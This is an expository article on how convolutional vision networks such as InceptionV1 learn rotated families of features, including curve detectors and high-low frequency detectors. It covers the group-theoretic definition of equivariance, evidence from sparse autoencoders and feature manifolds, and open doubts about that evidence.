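# Rotated and reflected feature families in convolutional vision networks

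## Convolution, rotation and what a family of features is

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer before it. An optimisation procedure, rather than an engineer, determines these patterns by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the network correctly labels most of its training photographs. Researchers who inspect a trained network find many versions of the same detector, each rotated to a different angle. For example, a network with a detector for curves that bulge upward also has detectors for curves that bulge left, right and downward, and usually several for the angles in between.

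A *feature* is a property of the input to which some part of the network responds, and a *feature family* is a set of features that are transformed copies of one template. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described these families at length in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* and reported finding at least some of them in every model trained on natural images that they had studied. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers. Other copies differ in size or hue, or are mirror images. Families are useful for working out what a network computes because an account of one member mostly applies to the rest, although their connections may differ slightly.

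### What a convolutional layer computes

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A *filter*, or kernel, is a much smaller grid of weights, for example 3×3. The layer places the filter over the upper-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, adds the nine products and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it slides the filter along by one pixel and does the same again, from left to right and from top to bottom. The filter has to fit wholly inside the image, so, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the output is a little smaller than the input: n pixels and a filter of width k leave n − k + 1 positions. With f for the image, ψ for the filter and x for a position, the formula is

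[f ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x).

Mathematicians call this cross-correlation and reserve "convolution" for a version in which the filter's argument has the opposite sign. The two are equivalent for a network that learns its own filters, as *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) points out, because training can find the filter's weights in either orientation.

A real layer has many filters. Each one spans all the grids the layer receives (three for the red, green and blue of a colour image) and produces one output grid, called a *channel*. A *unit*, or neuron, is one channel, meaning one function that the layer computes at every position. The *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, then replaces every negative sum with zero.

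The use of the same filter at every position is *weight sharing*, and it defines a convolution. Olah and colleagues write it as a rule about connections. Take the weight from unit a at one position to unit b at another, and move both positions by the same amount; the weight stays the same:

W[(x₁, y₁, a) → (x₂, y₂, b)] = W[(x₁+Δx, y₁+Δy, a) → (x₂+Δx, y₂+Δy, b)].

The rule covers shifts and no other change to the image.

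### InceptionV1 and its early layers

The best-studied feature families belong to a single network. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*, but most later work calls it InceptionV1. They built it for the 2014 challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The task was to sort pictures into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. Seven copies of the network, with their predictions combined, won with an error rate of 6.67%, the share of pictures whose correct label was not among the five best guesses. A single copy, run once on each picture, had an error rate of 10.07%.

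InceptionV1 takes a 224×224-pixel colour image and has 22 layers with weights, with a ReLU after every convolution. It begins with ordinary convolutions, followed by *Inception modules*. Each module applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a max-pooling step to the same input in parallel, then stacks the results. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. Researchers who study individual units have given the early layers the names below.

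| Layer | Operation | Units | Grid of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, two pixels per step | 64 | 112×112 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 64 | 56×56 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 192 | 56×56 |
| mixed3a | Inception module | 256 | 28×28 |
| mixed3b | Inception module | 480 | 28×28 |
| mixed4a | Inception module | 512 | 14×14 |

The first five layers, ending with mixed3b, have 1,056 units in total, few enough for people to examine one at a time. Nothing in the training recipe would obviously produce rotated copies of a feature. Szegedy and colleagues describe random crops, changes of aspect ratio, and distortions of colour and lighting, but no rotations.

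### Groups, invariance and equivariance

Researchers use group theory to define exactly what it means for units to be rotated copies. A *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). One member, the identity, must change nothing, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses the quarter turns of a square, C₄ = {0°, 90°, 180°, 270°}. Two turns of 90° make one of 180°, a turn of 270° undoes one of 90°, and 0° is the identity. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a group called Z₄ if addition wraps round after 3, so that 2 + 3 = 1. Mathematicians call C₄ and Z₄ isomorphic because they have the same structure. Zₙ is the corresponding group with n steps round the circle.

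A *group action* assigns each member of a group a way of transforming the elements of another set. The identity must leave every element unchanged, and applying two members in turn must give the same result as applying their combination. C₄ acts on images by rotating them. The *orbit* of an image is the set of all images that these rotations produce from it. An orbit usually contains four images, but the orbit of a centred straight line contains only two, because the line looks the same after half a turn.

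Let f be the function that takes an image x to the activations of some units. It is *invariant* if f(gx) = f(x) for every image and every g in the group, so turning the picture doesn't change the output. It is *equivariant* if f(gx) = g f(x). The g on the right acts on activations, and may act on them quite differently than on pixels, but its action must be fixed in advance and be the same for all images. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat invariance as the special case in which the action on the output does nothing. They consider equivariance in general more useful inside a network, because if a layer's features are all invariant, later layers cannot check whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement.

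A convolution is equivariant to shifts. Take a row of six pixels, 0 0 0 1 1 1, and the filter (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. The four outputs are 0 1 1 0. Move the picture one pixel to the right, so that the row is 0 0 0 0 1 1, and the outputs become 0 0 1 1. These are the old outputs, one step further to the right, with the last of them lost over the edge. The general proof is short. Write L_t f for the image shifted by t, which means (L_t f)(y) = f(y − t). Then

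[(L_t f) ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)) = [f ⋆ ψ](x − t),

where the middle step only renames y − t as y. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, also derives the converse: equivariance to shifts implies weight sharing.

A layer whose filter moves s pixels per step is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s pixels. InceptionV1 halves its grid three times before mixed3a, so mixed3a is exactly equivariant only to image shifts by multiples of eight pixels, and only away from the borders.

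Rotation breaks the argument. If L_r turns an image by the angle r, so that (L_r f)(y) = f(r⁻¹y), the same kind of substitution gives

(L_r f) ⋆ ψ = L_r [f ⋆ (L_{r⁻¹} ψ)].

The filter on the right-hand side is ψ turned in the opposite direction. So turning the image and then filtering it with ψ gives the turned output of a different filter. This matches the turned output of ψ for all images only if the turn leaves ψ unchanged, as it would a round blob.

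### One edge filter at four angles

The Sobel filter, a hand-made edge detector from classical image processing, illustrates this. It is shown below with a patch containing a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, and with the same patch rotated anticlockwise by 90° and 180°.

```
 filter        patch       turned 90°    turned 180°
-1  0  1      0  0  1       1  1  1        1  0  0
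-2  0  2      0  0  1       0  0  0        1  0  0
-1  0  1      0  0  1       0  0  0        1  0  0
```

On the original patch, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. When the patch is turned by 90°, the sum is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. At 180° it is −1 − 2 − 1 = −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. At 270° the result is 0 again.

So the unit is not invariant. It is also not equivariant under any action on its output. Over a full circle of quarter turns, its responses are 4, 0, 0, 0 and then 4 again. An action would need one fixed rule for how a quarter turn changes the response, but that rule would have to take 0 to 0 at one step and 0 to 4 at another.

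Three more units use the same Sobel filter turned by 90°, 180° and 270°. Image processing usually uses only two directions. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Sobel Edge Detector*, for example, gives the operator as a pair of kernels, one of them the other rotated by 90°. But an online demonstration from the University of Hamburg combines all four directions, since each kernel detects a change from low to high brightness and misses the reverse. The units here also miss the reverse, because the ReLU sets the −4 to 0. The table gives the responses of all four units after the ReLU, for the patch above and for one in which the edge stops short, with bright pixels only in the top two places of the right-hand column.

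| Patch | Unit at 0° | Unit at 90° | Unit at 180° | Unit at 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full edge | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full edge, turned 90° | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Full edge, turned 180° | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Short edge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short edge, turned 90° | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Short edge, turned 180° | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each quarter turn of any patch moves the whole list of responses one place to the right. This is a fixed action of C₄ on lists of four numbers, so the four units are equivariant together, although none is equivariant alone. Cohen and Welling state the general result that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of their output grids is equivariant while the individual grids are not. On a whole image, the grids also turn as well as changing places. The ReLU preserves equivariance because it treats each number separately, so applying it before or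 after the reordering gives the same result.

Invariance is now easy to get as well, by taking the largest of the four responses. This maximum is 4 for the full edge and 3 for the short one at every quarter turn, so it doesn't indicate which way the edge faces.

### Ten curve units and the group Z₁₀

Olah and colleagues interpret ten curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 in the same way. Here g belongs to Z₁₀, the rotations in steps of 36°, and f(x) = (curve₁(x), …, curve₁₀(x)) lists how strongly each unit responds at one position in the image. The element g acts on the image by rotating it about that position, and on the activations by reordering the ten units so that their orientations match the rotation. They say that this satisfies the definition "at least approximately". The qualification is needed because a pixel grid maps onto itself only under quarter turns, so rotating an image by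 36° requires interpolating between pixels, and because no constraint makes ten separately learned filters exact copies of each other. How closely the real units satisfy the definition has to be measured, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested them with rotated photographs and drawn curves.

The mapping has three caveats. One is that a network can be equivariant without any transformed copies of units. For example, suppose one number is the sum of the four Sobel responses, and another is the first response minus the second plus the third minus the fourth. For the short edge, this pair is (4, 2), and after a quarter turn it is (4, −2). For any patch, a quarter turn preserves the first number and reverses the sign of the second, so the pair is equivariant even though neither number is a rotated version of the other. A search for rotated units can therefore miss other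 forms of equivariance.

Real families also have gaps where an expected copy is missing. Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations covered by the ten curve units in mixed3b. Other units, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help to fill these gaps. Treating the family as ten even steps is therefore an idealisation, since none of the ten units responds fully to a curve whose orientation falls in a gap. Some gaps may appear only because units are examined one at a time. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and each feature can be spread over several units. Gorton found features that detect curves at orientations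 no single unit covered. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count, but the examples are enough to show that the network can represent a feature without having a single unit for it.

The formal definition does not cover variations that do not form a group, or that match no simple operation on the image. Olah and colleagues mention dog-head units that come in long-snouted and short-snouted versions. No rule for moving pixels turns one dog into the other, and repeatedly lengthening the snout never leads back to the start, whereas ten turns of 36° do. Olah and colleagues still count such cases as essentially the same phenomenon, which seems fair as a description of what the units look like.

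According to Olah and colleagues, a fully connected network, which has no weight sharing, learns Gabor filters (small patches of light and dark stripes that fade towards the edge) at many positions, orientations and sizes. Convolution shares weights across positions, which generally removes the need for copies at different positions. The first layer of a convolutional network still contains copies that differ in orientation, size and hue. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with weights from the TF-Slim version of InceptionV1, because its filters are cleaner than those of the original.

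Recurring templates also appear in newer networks. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reviews work by Babaiee and colleagues on depthwise-separable networks, in which each spatial filter operates on a single channel. Clustering millions of trained filters produced a few recognisable shapes at all depths. These resembled Gaussian bumps and their derivatives, of which the Sobel filter is a crude version. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, eight filters could replace thousands of trained parameters with comparable performance on ImageNet. This is good evidence for a small stock of templates but weaker evidence for families in the sense used here, because a cluster of similar filters need not contain one template at regularly spaced angles.

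InceptionV1 shares weights across positions but not across angles, yet training produced families of rotated detectors. These families may come from the statistics of natural images, from convolutional weight sharing, or from both together with the training process.

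## Curve detectors in ten orientations

The ten curve units in mixed3b are the best understood units in InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues expected to study them for a week but spent months. They chose curves to test the disputed claim that single units in a trained network respond to image properties that people can name. Curves are one step beyond edges, which most researchers already accepted as features. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the units are close enough to the input that someone can trace every connection back to it.

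Cammarata and colleagues separated four claims within the statement that a unit detects curves. The first is that curves themselves make the unit fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them. The second is that the unit fires for curves of many radii, colours and textures, and the third is that it has no important second function. The fourth is that the ten units together cover all orientations.

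### What makes one unit fire

Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. For the curve units it produced curves every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded differences between the images. This is good evidence for the first claim, because the method generates the curve from the unit itself rather than from a photograph that also contains other things. But these images show only what activates a unit most strongly. The unit could respond moderately to something quite different, so the researchers also examined photographs from ImageNet. For the manual part of this work, they concentrated on a single unit, number 379 in mixed3b, or 3b:379.

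This unit's value before the ReLU averages about −200. The unit fires, meaning the value is positive, in only 11% of cases, and the frequency of these activations falls exponentially with their size. The photographs with the highest values contain curves that match the feature visualization. Weakly positive values come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Values around zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, plus some curves about 45° from the preferred orientation. The most negative values come from curves rotated even further from it. The unit's value therefore reflects how well an image matches one curve at one angle, even below zero, where the ReLU removes these differences before they reach later layers.

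3b:379 responds to the curves in the photographs that excite it most strongly, although many of them show clocks, which raises the possibility that it detects clocks. Cammarata and colleagues traced the response to the curves by splitting the unit's value before the ReLU into contributions and turning these into pictures with feature visualization. They could split the value this way because it is a weighted sum of activations in mixed3a (plus a constant). Each contribution is one activation multiplied by its weight.

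Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with an opposing orientation. The sample had the same number of images from each band of activation, so rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. The labels separated cleanly by activation, from curves at strong activations to imperfect curves and then unrelated images at weaker ones.

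Strong responses are so rare in the full dataset that they barely show on a plot of frequencies, though this isn't apparent from an even sample. The unit responds weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors, which have a large effect when one kind of image is much more common than another. They therefore gave no figures for precision and recall, and instead weighted each activation by its size. If p(a) is the frequency of activation a, its contribution to the unit's average output is a × p(a), so one response of 1,000 counts as much as ten of 100. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's average output.

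The other 45% is a lot for a unit with no important second function. Cammarata and colleagues explain it as labelling errors and noise. Their attribution pictures show faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, and after hundreds of images he was seeing afterimages and could not always trust his eyes. But the pictures are weaker evidence here than they were for the clocks, because they are built from the mixed3a units that drive 3b:379. Some of those units detect curves, so an arc of some kind is likely to appear whenever 3b:379 fires. The true share of curves is probably above 55%, but it is hard to know by how much.

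### Rotated photographs, drawn curves and angles

To test the family as a whole, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs and recorded how each unit's response changed. A *tuning curve* plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus, here its orientation. Each of the ten tuning curves is roughly Gaussian and peaks at the unit's preferred angle. As one unit's response falls, the next one's rises, and this continues round the circle. Since only the angle of the photograph changes, this pattern shows that the units detect rotated versions of the same feature, but not that the feature is a curve.

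Drawn curves are better than photographs for testing how the detectors respond to orientation and radius, because a program can vary both while keeping everything else the same. Photographs come with no record of either. The drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and fill made little difference. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded partly to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, which makes sense if an edge is treated as a curve of infinite radius.

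One unit's responses form a triangle on a heat map of orientation against radius, because the unit responds to a wider range of orientations as the curve gets tighter. A straight line has only one orientation, while a tightly curved arc passes through many and a full circle passes through all of them. A tight arc can therefore be turned a long way and still contain a stretch at the unit's preferred angle.

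Given this tolerance, the units might respond to any shape with the right orientation, curved or not. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. On the heat map, two thin streaks replaced the triangle. Each streak marks the settings at which one arm of the angle lies along the tangent of the preferred curve. The response is strongest where the streaks meet, because there the corner most resembles the curve. They then tested a series of shapes from a sharp angle to a smooth arc. As the shapes became rounder, the peak response grew and the space between the streaks filled in until the triangle returned. The units therefore do respond to other shapes, but in proportion to how curved those shapes are. Of all the experiments, this one most directly tests whether the feature is really a curve.

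### The family in four layers

InceptionV1 has curve units in four successive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. To compare them, Cammarata and colleagues used *radial tuning curves*, which are tuning curves plotted around a circle. The direction from the centre gives the orientation of the stimulus, and the distance gives the activation. The curve for a unit with one preferred orientation forms a single petal.

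The units in conv2d2 are of two types. *Concentric curve* units respond to several small nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. Cammarata and colleagues suspect that these units give later ones their tolerance for different radii. *Combed edge* units respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles, and also to curves. Both types have a main petal and a weaker one 180° away, which Cammarata and colleagues call an *echo*. A curve that bulges upward therefore also slightly excites the units for curves that bulge downward.

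Mixed3a has curve units without the nesting. They look much like those in mixed3b but still have echoes, which the mixed3b units lack. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced the weights between these layers and manually built artificial curve units whose responses approximate those of the natural units across a range of radii and orientations.

In mixed4a, curve detectors no longer form a clear family. This layer has units for spirals and boundaries, and it is the first to represent three-dimensional form. Several of its units respond to curves, but Cammarata and colleagues think most of them are tied to particular objects, though they admit that classifying such units is a matter of judgement. Unit 406, for example, is better described as a detector for tilted circles than for upward curves, because the photographs that excite it show the rims of cups and pans from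 an oblique view. This would explain why it also responds to curves at two other angles.

### Combing

The feature visualizations of curve units unexpectedly show fine lines crossing the curve's edge at right angles, both inwards and outwards, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this *combing*. It appears in many models, including some trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, rather than on ImageNet. There is a faint parallel in biology. When a similar procedure was applied to a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, the most effective stimuli included a circle with lines projecting outwards.

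Cammarata and colleagues list several possible causes of combing and favour none. Spokes meet the rim of a wheel at right angles, and so do the marks round a clock face, so combing may match curved objects that are common in photographs. Combing might help detect fur. Or perpendicular lines might supply contrast, since a curve stands out more from surroundings that run in a different direction.

The remaining proposal is that combing has no use and is a by-product of how the network builds a curve detector. The detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a texture of parallel lines, so parallel lines beside the curve should inhibit it, but only up to a point. One way to get limited inhibition is to suppress a unit that would otherwise excite the detector, since the ReLU prevents that unit's output from falling below zero. A small excitatory connection from perpendicular lines would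 serve this purpose without any dedicated units. Consistent with this, perpendicular lines in conv2d0 inhibit the edge detectors of conv2d1.

Straight-line detectors and almost all shape detectors derived from lines also show combing. This is evidence against wheels and clocks being the whole explanation, and it fits the by-product account somewhat better. Nobody has yet run an experiment that decides between the two explanations.

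### Doubts about the evidence

Thin wisps run through the triangles on the heat maps, where a barely perceptible change in orientation or radius changes the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues therefore call the detectors fragile, and they expect that a search over all possible pixel changes would find worse cases. They do not rebut this criticism, and point out that the Gabor units in conv2d1 already have the same problem.

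The ten curve detectors can have jagged tuning and still be equivariant if they all have the same jags, but this is unlikely because they learned their weights separately. The family probably fits the definition of equivariance well in broad outline but less well in fine detail.

The ten units are a small and perhaps flattering sample of the 480 in mixed3b. One author of the study did all the hand-labelling, which covers only one of the ten. But the labelled images were sampled at random within each band of activation, and the tests with rotated photographs and drawn curves cover all ten units. Gorton has since repeated the drawn-curve test on a PyTorch copy of the network, after correcting differences from the original that had significantly altered the copy's behaviour. The results for the ten units look secure, but they are weak evidence about a typical unit. Cammarata and colleagues accept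 that not every unit is meaningful.

A further objection to feature visualization is that an optimised image is unlike anything in the network's training data, so a unit may respond to it for reasons that don't apply to photographs. This hardly matters for the curve units, because photographs and drawings are enough to support the same conclusion. The objection is more serious for combing, which shows most clearly in the optimised images. For most other units in the network, researchers have little evidence beyond a visualization and a handful of photographs.

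The gaps between the ten units weaken the claim that the family covers all orientations. What Cammarata and colleagues call "double curve" units partly fill these gaps, but the output of such a unit doesn't show which of its two curves is present.

### Features in the gaps

Gorton approached the problem through *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents features as combinations of units and can therefore have more features than units. A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations. It approximates the activations x at one image position by

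x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input.

The training data were activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, repeated and shuffled to a total of 5 billion. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. In mixed3b the autoencoder covered only the branch with 5×5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated, and had eight features for every unit. This branch has 96 units in Szegedy and colleagues' design, which makes 768 features.

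Some of these features closely match the known curve units, and others fill several of the gaps on the radial tuning curve. Gorton plots only a selection, so the size of the enlarged family is unknown.

Unit 359, one of the double curve units, breaks down mainly into two features that each detect a single curve and a third that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single features grew, as one would expect if the network represents the two curves separately but uses the same unit for both. Unit 359 is ambiguous on its own, but the activity of other units at the same position can determine which curve is present.

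Gorton later reported that restricting the autoencoder to one branch was partly a mistake. An autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b found no feature that lay entirely on the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated features had about 80% of their weight there, and these tended to be the curve detectors. The features found earlier remain valid, but the single-branch autoencoder must have missed others that spread across branches.

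### Ten detectors or a ring

A dictionary can supply detectors for the gaps between the ten orientations, so the number ten seems to describe the family's units more than the family itself. Orientation is continuous and repeats after 360°, so the network might represent it as a closed loop in activation space, with each detector marking one stretch of the loop. Papers on the subject call such a curved structure a *manifold*.

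If so, counting the features of a sparse autoencoder would be misleading. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a perfect circle. With 4, 8 and 24 features, the autoencoders divided the circle into progressively finer arcs, and adding features kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. A circle has no natural parts, so the number of "detectors" depended on the size of the dictionary. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the tiling disappeared and a few features were enough. Curve activations vary widely in strength, so the second case may be closer to InceptionV1, but Michaud and colleagues leave open which one real networks resemble.

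Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features is active for every point of the manifold and works like a set of coordinates. In *shattering*, each region has its own features. *Dilution* lies in between, with many overlapping, partly redundant features. Autoencoders trained on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a curve such as the sequence of years took far more features than the curve has dimensions, and single features had bump-shaped tuning curves over a limited range. These features clearly resemble curve detectors, but this is only an analogy, since none of the activations came from a vision network.

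The main evidence in InceptionV1 comes from *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of directions. The method selects the few blocks with the largest overall activation but doesn't restrict how directions combine within a block, so one block can represent a whole curved structure. On artificial data with known circles, spheres and other shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves at all orientations, including those in the gaps between the ten detectors.

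Fel and colleagues then drew curves at every orientation θ and recorded the block's contribution m(θ). Because θ is periodic, m(θ) is a closed loop, and a Fourier series describes it:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω [a_ω cos(ωθ) + b_ω sin(ωθ)], with ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Each harmonic ω has its own plane, in which the activations circle ω times as the curve rotates once. The first harmonic accounts for 59% of the variance, the second for 18% and the third for 12%. Together, these three planes account for 89% of the variance and use six of the block's 16 available dimensions.

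This generalizes the equivariance described earlier for Z₁₀. Turning the curve by any angle φ, not only by multiples of 36°, advances harmonic ω by ωφ. If the loop in each plane is a circle, the action on the activations is a rotation of each plane by its ωφ, and no reordering of units is needed.

The second harmonic may also account for the echoes, because it has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned by 180°, whereas the first harmonic reverses its sign. Suppose a unit's input is α cos θ + β cos 2θ, with θ measured from its preferred orientation. The input is then α + β at the peak and β − α on the opposite side. If α = 2 and β = 1, these are 3 and −1, and the ReLU removes the second. If α = 1 and β = 2, they are 3 and 1, which gives an echo a third as high as the main petal. Fel and colleagues make the related suggestion that curve units whose responses repeat every 180°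 read from the second harmonic. Their suggestion is an inference from the shape of the tuning, and tracing the weights would test it.

The Fourier result can't be used to tell whether the curve detectors form a ring or just a list. Fel and colleagues found it far from chance when they compared it with a random baseline, but a plain list of detectors would also pass this test. Suppose there were ten units whose responses to orientation were identical smooth bumps, 36° apart, with no other structure. As the curve turned, their ten activations would also trace a closed loop, and because broad bumps contain little fine detail, most of the variance would fall in the first few harmonics. The split of 59, 18 and 12% measures how broad the tuning is.

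Curves at orientations between those of the ten units provide better evidence. If the layer had no other curve detectors, these curves should produce only a weak and ambiguous response, yet both Gorton's features and the block found by Fel and colleagues respond to them. The layer as a whole therefore represents orientation more evenly than its best-known units do. However, a method built to find blocks tends to group the curves into one block, just as a method built to find directions tends to split them.

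Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of curve features is an artefact of sparse autoencoders, not a property of the network. This is plausible for the extra features but less so for the ten units, which the network learned in training rather than an analyst choosing them. The network also applies the ReLU to each unit separately, so the units are part of its computation and not an arbitrary set of axes for describing the ring. The most defensible reading is that mixed3b represents orientation as a ring and that its units sample the ring unevenly.

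The two descriptions can be compatible. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text so that it can break the line in the right place. They found ten features, each active over a range of counts, and compared them to curve detectors. They also found that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and that six dimensions capture 95% of the variance. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks at the features. They treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object.

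They also showed that the model uses this representation of the count. When they replaced the part of the activations that encodes one count with the average for another, the model broke the line in a different place. The equivalent experiment in InceptionV1 would move the mixed3b activations along the ring without changing the image, then check whether the mixed4a units respond as if the curve had rotated.

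## High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen of the 256 units in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and smooth or blurred content on the other. These high-low frequency detectors are named for *spatial frequency*, the number of times brightness rises and falls over a given distance. Fur and woven cloth have high spatial frequencies, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus background has low ones. Each unit has a preferred direction. For example, one fires when the texture is to the left of the smooth area, and another fires when it is above. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) examines what these units respond to and traces their connections to earlier and later layers.

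The curve units in mixed3b get much of their orientation from smaller curve units in earlier layers. The high-low frequency units mostly have no such predecessors, so studying them may show where a family of rotated features begins.

High-low frequency detectors also came as a surprise. Schubert and colleagues would not have guessed that they existed, and found them only while cataloguing the early layers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that the detectors confused them at first, though they later came to see them as simple and useful. Curve detectors were easier to expect, because curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect and neuroscientists had already found curve-selective cells in animals.

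*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) had already described units similar to high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The paper connected these units with a large literature on *second-order boundaries*, where the two sides differ in texture or contrast rather than in brightness. Vision scientists had studied the detection of such boundaries for years, but nobody seems to have predicted that an image classifier would develop a whole family of units for it.

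### What makes them fire

For all the units, feature visualization produced images with high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other. This contrast remained when Schubert and colleagues generated several images for one unit and rewarded differences between them.

Schubert and colleagues then looked at the ImageNet photographs that most strongly excite unit 136. Many show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the unit also fires where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark. The frequency changes in these places although no object ends there, so they distinguish high-low units from boundary detectors. By the same logic, an outline between two equally smooth surfaces should excite a high-low unit very little, even if a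 person can easily see the boundary.

"High-Low Frequency Detectors" measures the effect of orientation using test images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. It varies the orientation of the whole image and the ratio between the two frequencies, because the difference the units need was not known in advance. Each unit responded only within a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360°. The full circle is necessary because rotating an image by 180° swaps the fine and coarse sides, which makes a different stimulus.

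Schubert and colleagues conclude that the units are rotationally equivariant. The tuning curves broadly support this, but they don't report how evenly the fifteen units are spaced around the circle (even spacing would be 24°) or how closely the curves match. They also did not hand-sort photographs, as Cammarata did for the curve unit 3b:379. The best evidence that the units are copies of one feature comes from the weights.

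### Two possible wirings

A unit can acquire a direction in at least two ways. Under what Schubert and colleagues call the equivariant→equivariant hypothesis, the previous layer already contains units for oriented changes of frequency, and mixed3a passes on or refines their output. Under the invariant→equivariant hypothesis, the previous layer only has units that respond to fine or smooth texture regardless of its orientation, and the new unit gets its direction from where it detects each kind of texture.

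The two hypotheses predict different weights. Under the first, high-low units with different directions should take their input from different units in conv2d2. Under the second, they should all use the same inputs in different spatial arrangements.

Schubert and colleagues started with unit 110 of mixed3a. Most of its strong inputs from conv2d2 fell into two groups, one that appeared to respond to high-frequency textures and one that appeared to respond to low-frequency textures. One group excites the unit from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The remaining high-low units had the same two groups of inputs, but with the regions of excitation and inhibition in different places. This wiring matches the prediction of the invariant→equivariant hypothesis, and Olah and colleagues consider it probably the simplest form of equivariant circuit.

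### The two frequency factors

To check that the two groups were more than an impression, Schubert and colleagues used *non-negative matrix factorization*, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few patterns multiplied by non-negative amounts. Let W_d[p, c] be the weight to detector d from input unit c at relative position p. With 192 units in conv2d2 and a 3×3 grid of positions, each detector has 1,728 such weights. The factorization replaces them with

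W_d[p, c] ≈ A_d[p] h[c] + B_d[p] l[c], with h[c] ≥ 0 and l[c] ≥ 0.

The lists h and l, which all the detectors share, measure how much each input unit belongs to each factor. The grids A_d and B_d contain the spatial weights, which alone determine a detector's direction. The method is one-sided because h and l must be non-negative, while A_d and B_d can have either sign. A factor needs spatial weights of both signs to excite a detector from one side and inhibit it from the other.

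Feature visualization produced a generic high-frequency image for the first factor and a generic low-frequency image for the second. Schubert and colleagues call these factors the *HF-factor* and the *LF-factor*. Each combines several conv2d2 units. The five units shown for the HF-factor have amounts between 0.55 and 0.93, and the five shown for the LF-factor have amounts between 0.34 and 0.44.

The HF-factor and LF-factor were also tested on drawn textures, each with a single frequency, at different rotations. Their responses depended on frequency but little on rotation. Averaged over rotations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. This test matters because the weights alone would not prove that the inputs are invariant to rotation.

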